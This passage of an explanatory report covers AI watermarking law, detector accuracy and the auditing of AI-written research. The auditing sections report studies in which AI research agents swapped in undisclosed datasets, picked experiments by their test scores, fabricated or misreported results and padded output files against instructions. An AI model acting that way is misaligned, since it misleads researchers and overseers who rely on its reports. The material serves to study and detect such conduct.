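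All of this information comes from the companies. Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no public tool could test the watermarks in use and that no organisation existed to carry out or accredit audits. Outsiders could confirm Anthropic's assurance that the text contains no hidden characters, because they needed only the text to do so. No one knows how often marks are present and readable in the text people encounter. OpenAI has since given some researchers, including groups at Cornell and ETH Zurich, access to its detector, and they may be able to provide the first independent figures.

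Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

### The rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text it produces, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

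The fourth paragraph covers labels meant for people rather than machines. Organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) describes an odd result of this exemption, which is that an article written entirely by AI may need no label, while Claude may mark an email it has only proofread.

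The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations have signed. The Commission and the EU's AI Board accept the code as an adequate way to show compliance with Article 50, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The code combines signed metadata with watermarks. It doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, where detection works worst.

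Companies had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add marks to systems that were on the market before August, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Companies that break Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Under an October 2025 amendment, its main duties start on 2 August 2026. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed hidden information in their systems' output about the provider, the system and the time of creation, offer users a visible label, and give the public a free tool to check for the hidden information. From 2027, large online platforms must look for such records and show users what they contain. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users add similar records to what they capture.

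China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and also cover text. Providers must add visible or audible labels in many cases, and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label. If it's missing but the platform detects other signs of generation, the platform must tell users that it suspects the content is AI-generated. Accidental traces therefore have a legal role in China when the deliberate mark is missing. However, a platform's detector may be no better than the ones that performed so poorly on pictures from X.

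### Open-weight models

These rules work best when a company runs the model on its own servers. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) explains that anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls how it samples tokens. Such users can therefore leave out the watermarking step. Google's open-source release of SynthID-Text helps those who want to mark their output, but others can choose not to use it.

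Developers can instead build the mark into the model's weights. GaussMark adds a small amount of random noise to one of the model's weight matrices and uses that noise as the key. The detector calculates which small change to the weights would make the text more probable, then checks whether that change points in the same direction as the noise. Stable Signature similarly marks images by further training the part of a diffusion model that produces the final picture. Dao and colleagues say users can't easily switch off such marks, but their experiments measured false alarms and detection, not whether a mark survives further training. Developers also have to choose to add the mark, and existing copies of a model released without one will stay unmarked.

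### Privacy

The published version of SynthID-Text contains no information about users, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say that their marks don't identify anyone. Outsiders can't verify this, because a company could give each customer a different key and find out who generated a text by trying all the keys. Nemecek and colleagues note that no test of the text would distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key, so only an audit of how the company manages its keys could show which it uses. Anonymity is a design choice, since other watermarks can carry a short message, such as an account number.

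Signed metadata can expose people who have never used AI. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, and the record attached to the file could reveal her identity. Removing the record would protect her but also remove evidence that the footage is genuine.

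### Machine-made and genuine

A detected mark is evidence that a particular company's system processed a file or text, but the absence of a mark is much weaker evidence that a person made it. Suppose half of 1,000 pictures sent to a newsroom are generated, and 60% of the generated ones have a readable mark. The newsroom can identify those 300, but the remaining 700 include 200 generated pictures. An unmarked picture therefore has a 29% chance of being generated, even with no false detections. If marking became more common, that chance would fall, but editors might trust unmarked pictures too much.

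Showing that something is genuine requires a record from its origin. Some cameras can sign photographs with C2PA as they take them, and news organisations can sign what they publish. A valid signature shows which device or organisation signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone could stage an event or photograph a generated picture on a screen. Many honest photographers will keep using equipment that doesn't sign files, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a photograph is fake.

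Writing has no equivalent of a camera that signs its photos. A text editor could sign a document to confirm that someone typed it, but a person can type out a model's answer. Drafts, notes and other records of how the work was done are better evidence of who wrote it.

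## Auditing machine-produced work with weak or ageing evidence

Much of the material that schools, journals and newsrooms check arrives without drafts, signed records or readable watermarks. These institutions will therefore keep using detectors, even though a detector's accuracy can change whenever a new generator appears. A weak detector can still be informative if its users know how accurate it is.

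### What a flag is worth

Suppose a publisher runs a detector with a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 manuscripts, of which 1,000 are machine-made. It will wrongly flag about 90 of the 9,000 genuine manuscripts. How many of the 1,000 it catches depends on which models produced them. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 99% of the rewrites by one new Meta version but 3.8% of those by the next.

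| | Detector catches 99% | Detector catches 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made manuscripts flagged | 990 | 38 |
| Genuine manuscripts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 92% | 30% |
| Machine-made share of unflagged manuscripts | 0.1% | 9.7% |

After such a collapse, most flagged authors are innocent, although the false positive rate hasn't changed. Passing the check is also very weak evidence that a person wrote the manuscript, because 9.7% of unflagged manuscripts are machine-made, compared with 10% of all manuscripts. The publisher's only warning is a sharp drop in flagged manuscripts, which is easy to mistake for a fall in AI use.

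### Estimating the total

An auditor who only wants to know how common machine-made items are can correct for the detector's errors. The flag rate is the machine-made share times the true positive rate, plus the genuine share times the false positive rate. Solving for the machine-made share gives

machine-made share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

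The working detector flags 10.8% of the manuscripts, and (10.8 − 1) / (99 − 1) gives the correct share of machine-made manuscripts, 10%. After the collapse it flags 1.28%. An auditor who still assumes a true positive rate of 99% would calculate (1.28 − 1) / (99 − 1), or 0.3%, and report that machine-made manuscripts have almost disappeared. If half of the machine-made manuscripts came from the new model, the estimate would be 5.1%. A gradual switch to the new model would therefore look like a steady decline in AI use.

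Using the correct figure of 3.8% brings the estimate back to 10% but makes it very imprecise. With 10,000 manuscripts, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 2% to 18%, compared with 9.4% to 10.6% for the working detector. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If that rate is really 1.2% rather than 1%, the estimate rises to 16%, compared with 10.2% for the working detector.

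Auditors rarely know which models people used, so they should report a range for the machine-made share. In this example, a flag rate of 1.28% is compatible with a share of 0.3% if everyone used the old model and 10% if everyone used the new one.

### When and how to test a detector again

Nakajima and Mizuno argue that whether a detector needs retesting depends on which models have appeared since the last test, rather than on how much time has passed. They recommend treating a detector's accuracy as provisional and checking it again each time a new model is released, on earlier models as well as the new one.

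Twenty rewrites by the new model are enough to reveal a collapse in detection like the one above. The detector would catch nearly all of them if it still worked, and about one if it didn't. Measuring the false positive rate takes many more texts. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 genuine texts, its true false positive rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

These tests require samples of known origin. A journal could have each new model rewrite some abstracts it published before ChatGPT, then keep the rewrites, because the model may later be withdrawn. It should also withhold some samples from the detector's maker. If the maker trains the detector on them, a good result will no longer show how well it works on unfamiliar text.

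Until retraining is possible, an older set of detectors may still be useful for estimating totals. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 22 specialised detectors on models that preceded Muse-Glimmer, and together these caught 82% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A single detector trained on the same 22 versions missed more than half. The full set of 23 specialised detectors wrongly flagged about 12% of human abstracts. An auditor can adjust an estimated total for these false positives, but the rate is too high for an editor to fairly accuse individual authors based on these results alone.

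The same distinction applies to more accurate detectors. In the first example, the auditor can subtract the 90 false flags to find out how many manuscripts are machine-made, but can't tell which 90 authors are innocent. To judge a single manuscript, the auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as drafts.

Any published accuracy figure should be accompanied by the detector's version and threshold, the generators tested, the kind of text and the date. The 2026 NeurIPS screening, for example, used a version of Pangram that the company has since retired, so an accuracy figure labelled only "Pangram" could apply to a different version from the one used in the screening.

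### Whether the reported work took place

When a laboratory has an AI agent carry out research, everyone already knows that a machine wrote the report. Readers need to know whether the experiments took place as described, and even a perfect text detector would not help, because it would flag every such report. Table forensics like those in *TAB-AUDIT* can help only if a model invented the digits.

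In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't know the answers from their training data. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%.

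In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. It had used smaller or newly invented datasets instead of the one provided, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed changes in two of its 20 runs. Someone reading only the paper would have no reason to suspect that the very good score came from different data.

Both systems also selected experiments partly by their test results, which inflates the reported performance. In one trial, the researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system then chose that candidate 49% of the time, though it had never chosen it before the reversal. A finished paper shows only the chosen experiment, while the logs also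 show the discarded ones.

### Auditors with and without the files

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help an auditor. For each of four flaws, they collected 200 research projects, half of them with the flaw. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Flaw | Caught, paper alone | Wrongly flagged, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
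|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about the same as guessing, to 74.0%. The same model judged the same projects, so the gain comes from the files. But part of the gain resulted from how the test was designed. Some flaws were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. They describe adding one of these, the use of test data in training, by changing the code and logs but not the paper, so an auditor who saw only the paper would have had nothing to find. Detection also improved, however, for poor benchmark choices and selective reporting, which the systems had produced themselves.

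If 100 of 1,000 projects had one of these flaws, this auditor would catch about 78 of them with access to the files, but it would also flag 270 sound projects, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference (5.42). Reviewing agents that could also read the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower, Kimi Code's 0.86 lower and Codex's 0.42 lower.

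These lower scores can't be attributed to the files alone, because the second group of reviewers used different models and instructions. They also didn't score any human papers for comparison. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. They compared every paper with its files and found mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

Many of these discrepancies are invisible in the text. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* had already warned that even if every ablation study in a paper were invented, a reviewer who read only the paper couldn't tell. Chen and colleagues examined 54 submissions to a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. Their auditor, a coding agent that read and ran the code, found fabrications in over 70% of the submissions and in 59% of the accepted papers. The AI reviewers, which relied mainly on the text, missed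 more than 85% of these fabrications. The comparison counts only problems that the coding agent found, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers caught any that the agent missed.

Human reviewers with access to the files also found many problems. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers on AI. Volunteers received the code, logs and raw outputs for 140 of them and reported integrity problems in 39 (28%). Chen and colleagues' agent found fabrications in only 10% of a sample of 30 papers from the same system. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the volunteers were looking for more kinds of problem, including invented citations and badly designed experiments. At least 31 of the 39 papers were flagged by only one reviewer, in some cases because nobody else had reviewed them.

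Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews with the lowest rating but only 2.0% of those with the highest rating given. Tang and colleagues conclude that these problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. But reviewers who find an invented result will give the paper a low rating, so the pattern doesn't show that papers that look good are free of integrity problems.

The highest failure rate comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine agents 15 open research problems proposed by scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. An automated judge compared the resulting papers with their code and logs, and 114 of 135 failed. The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it broke any one integrity condition. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the model behind the most successful agent, which had 11 of its 15 papers pass. Alfaqeeh and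 colleagues therefore had another company's model rejudge 30 of the papers. The second judge ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

### Reading the code and logs

An auditor can check a reported accuracy against the log of the experiment it describes, regardless of which model wrote the text. The check stays the same when a new generator overuses different words or digits, although that generator may make different kinds of errors.

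The simplest checks need no language model. A program described in *VeriLoop* (2026) searches the logs for each reported decimal, checks that a mean and its standard deviation appear on the same line, and looks for losses reported as gains. In a test on 16 prepared projects, it found five of seven defects. A coding agent that could read but not change the files found all seven and passed the nine sound projects. Seven defects are too few to show that the agent rarely misses one.

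Stored logs can expose many false results. Chen and colleagues found 206 results that contradicted the program's actual output, and 86% of these conflicted with existing logs or other files. A new run exposed only 10%. Finding the 1,174 misdescribed experiments usually requires reading the code.

Searching the files for a number is also a poor test of where it came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87% to 95% of numbers taken from the wrong experiment, because they occur somewhere in the files. Their program also checks whether the surrounding words identify the right source. People agreed with its decision on 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all claims. In a separate test sample, people could trace 57% of the claims it had not certified, so a failed check is a reason to look further rather than proof of fabrication.

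Auditing by language model is fairly quick. Lee and colleagues' agents took about 14 hours per paper, and the judge took about 28 minutes. But the auditor's error rates can change with its model, so it needs regular testing, as a text detector does. On 30 papers, Chen and colleagues' method flagged 144 claims when it ran on Claude Code, and experts confirmed 142. When it ran on Codex, it flagged 337, and experts confirmed 270. Claude Code was more often right but apparently missed many fabrications, which suggests that the overall fabrication rate of 21.2%, based on Claude Code, is too low.

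False alarms can also be hard to recognise. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 flags on scientific code that had passed its tests. Some flags pointed to real differences between the code and its description, while others resulted from contradictory instructions or from tests too weak to distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

Agents can also check one another's work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five cases, found in the records of two projects, in which subordinate agents invented or misreported results. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

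### Running the work again

A rerun can show whether the code produces the reported result, but it costs much more than reading. *ReproBridge* (2026) allows up to 24 hours per paper and eight high-end graphics processors for experiments that need them. That is up to 192 processor-hours, or $576 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Producing a paper with FARS cost about $1,120 on average, so a full rerun could cost about half as much as the original work. Auditors can save money by rerunning only the main results.

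A successful rerun doesn't prove that the experiment was real. For example, the program in Chen and colleagues' sample with a built-in success rate of 0.85 will give about 85% every time. Rerunning the analysis of the fabricated corneal trial would also reproduce its results, because the data were invented. An auditor therefore has to read the code and find out where the data came from.

A rerun can also fail because the auditor made a mistake. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that organisers of the 2026 ICML conference withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong. The rerun had compared running times in different units. The study also cites a test in which agents sometimes copied a paper's numbers when missing materials prevented a rerun. To guard against this, *ReproBridge* has a second agent check the executed code and logs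 for copied measurements and altered outputs.

### Raw data and tamper-evident logs

An auditor who has the raw data can run the same kinds of checks as on patient records, often in seconds. But agents can fabricate raw data too. In *PRBench* (2026), a test of reproducing physics papers, agents whose simulations failed sometimes filled the output files with constants or values from simple formulas, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. The files still had the required format. In such cases, the auditor needs a record of how the files were produced.

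A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries detectable. In a common design called a hash chain, the program calculates a digest for each entry from that entry and the previous digest. Changing the third entry changes its digest and therefore every digest after it. An auditor who saved the latest digest before the change will see that it no longer matches the chain.

Recording events takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds each, while a single model call typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Checking a long log can also require little data. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. Storing the log, protecting privacy and having an independent party hold the digests may be more demanding.

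That independent party is essential because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, someone who controls both the log and the checking program can rewrite the log from any point and recalculate the chain. They can also delete the latest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. An outside party that holds the latest digest and the number of entries can detect both changes.

A log with an intact hash chain may still be incomplete or false from the start. If an agent's software never records a failed experiment, or records one that never ran, the chain will still be intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed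 all 28.

An outside log needs to cover every way the agent can act. For computing experiments, the operator of the machines could keep this log. If a paper reports 40 hours of training on eight processors, the operator's usage records should show about 320 processor-hours. A clinical trial needs records from outside the computer, such as hospital appointments and pharmacy deliveries, to show that its patients existed.
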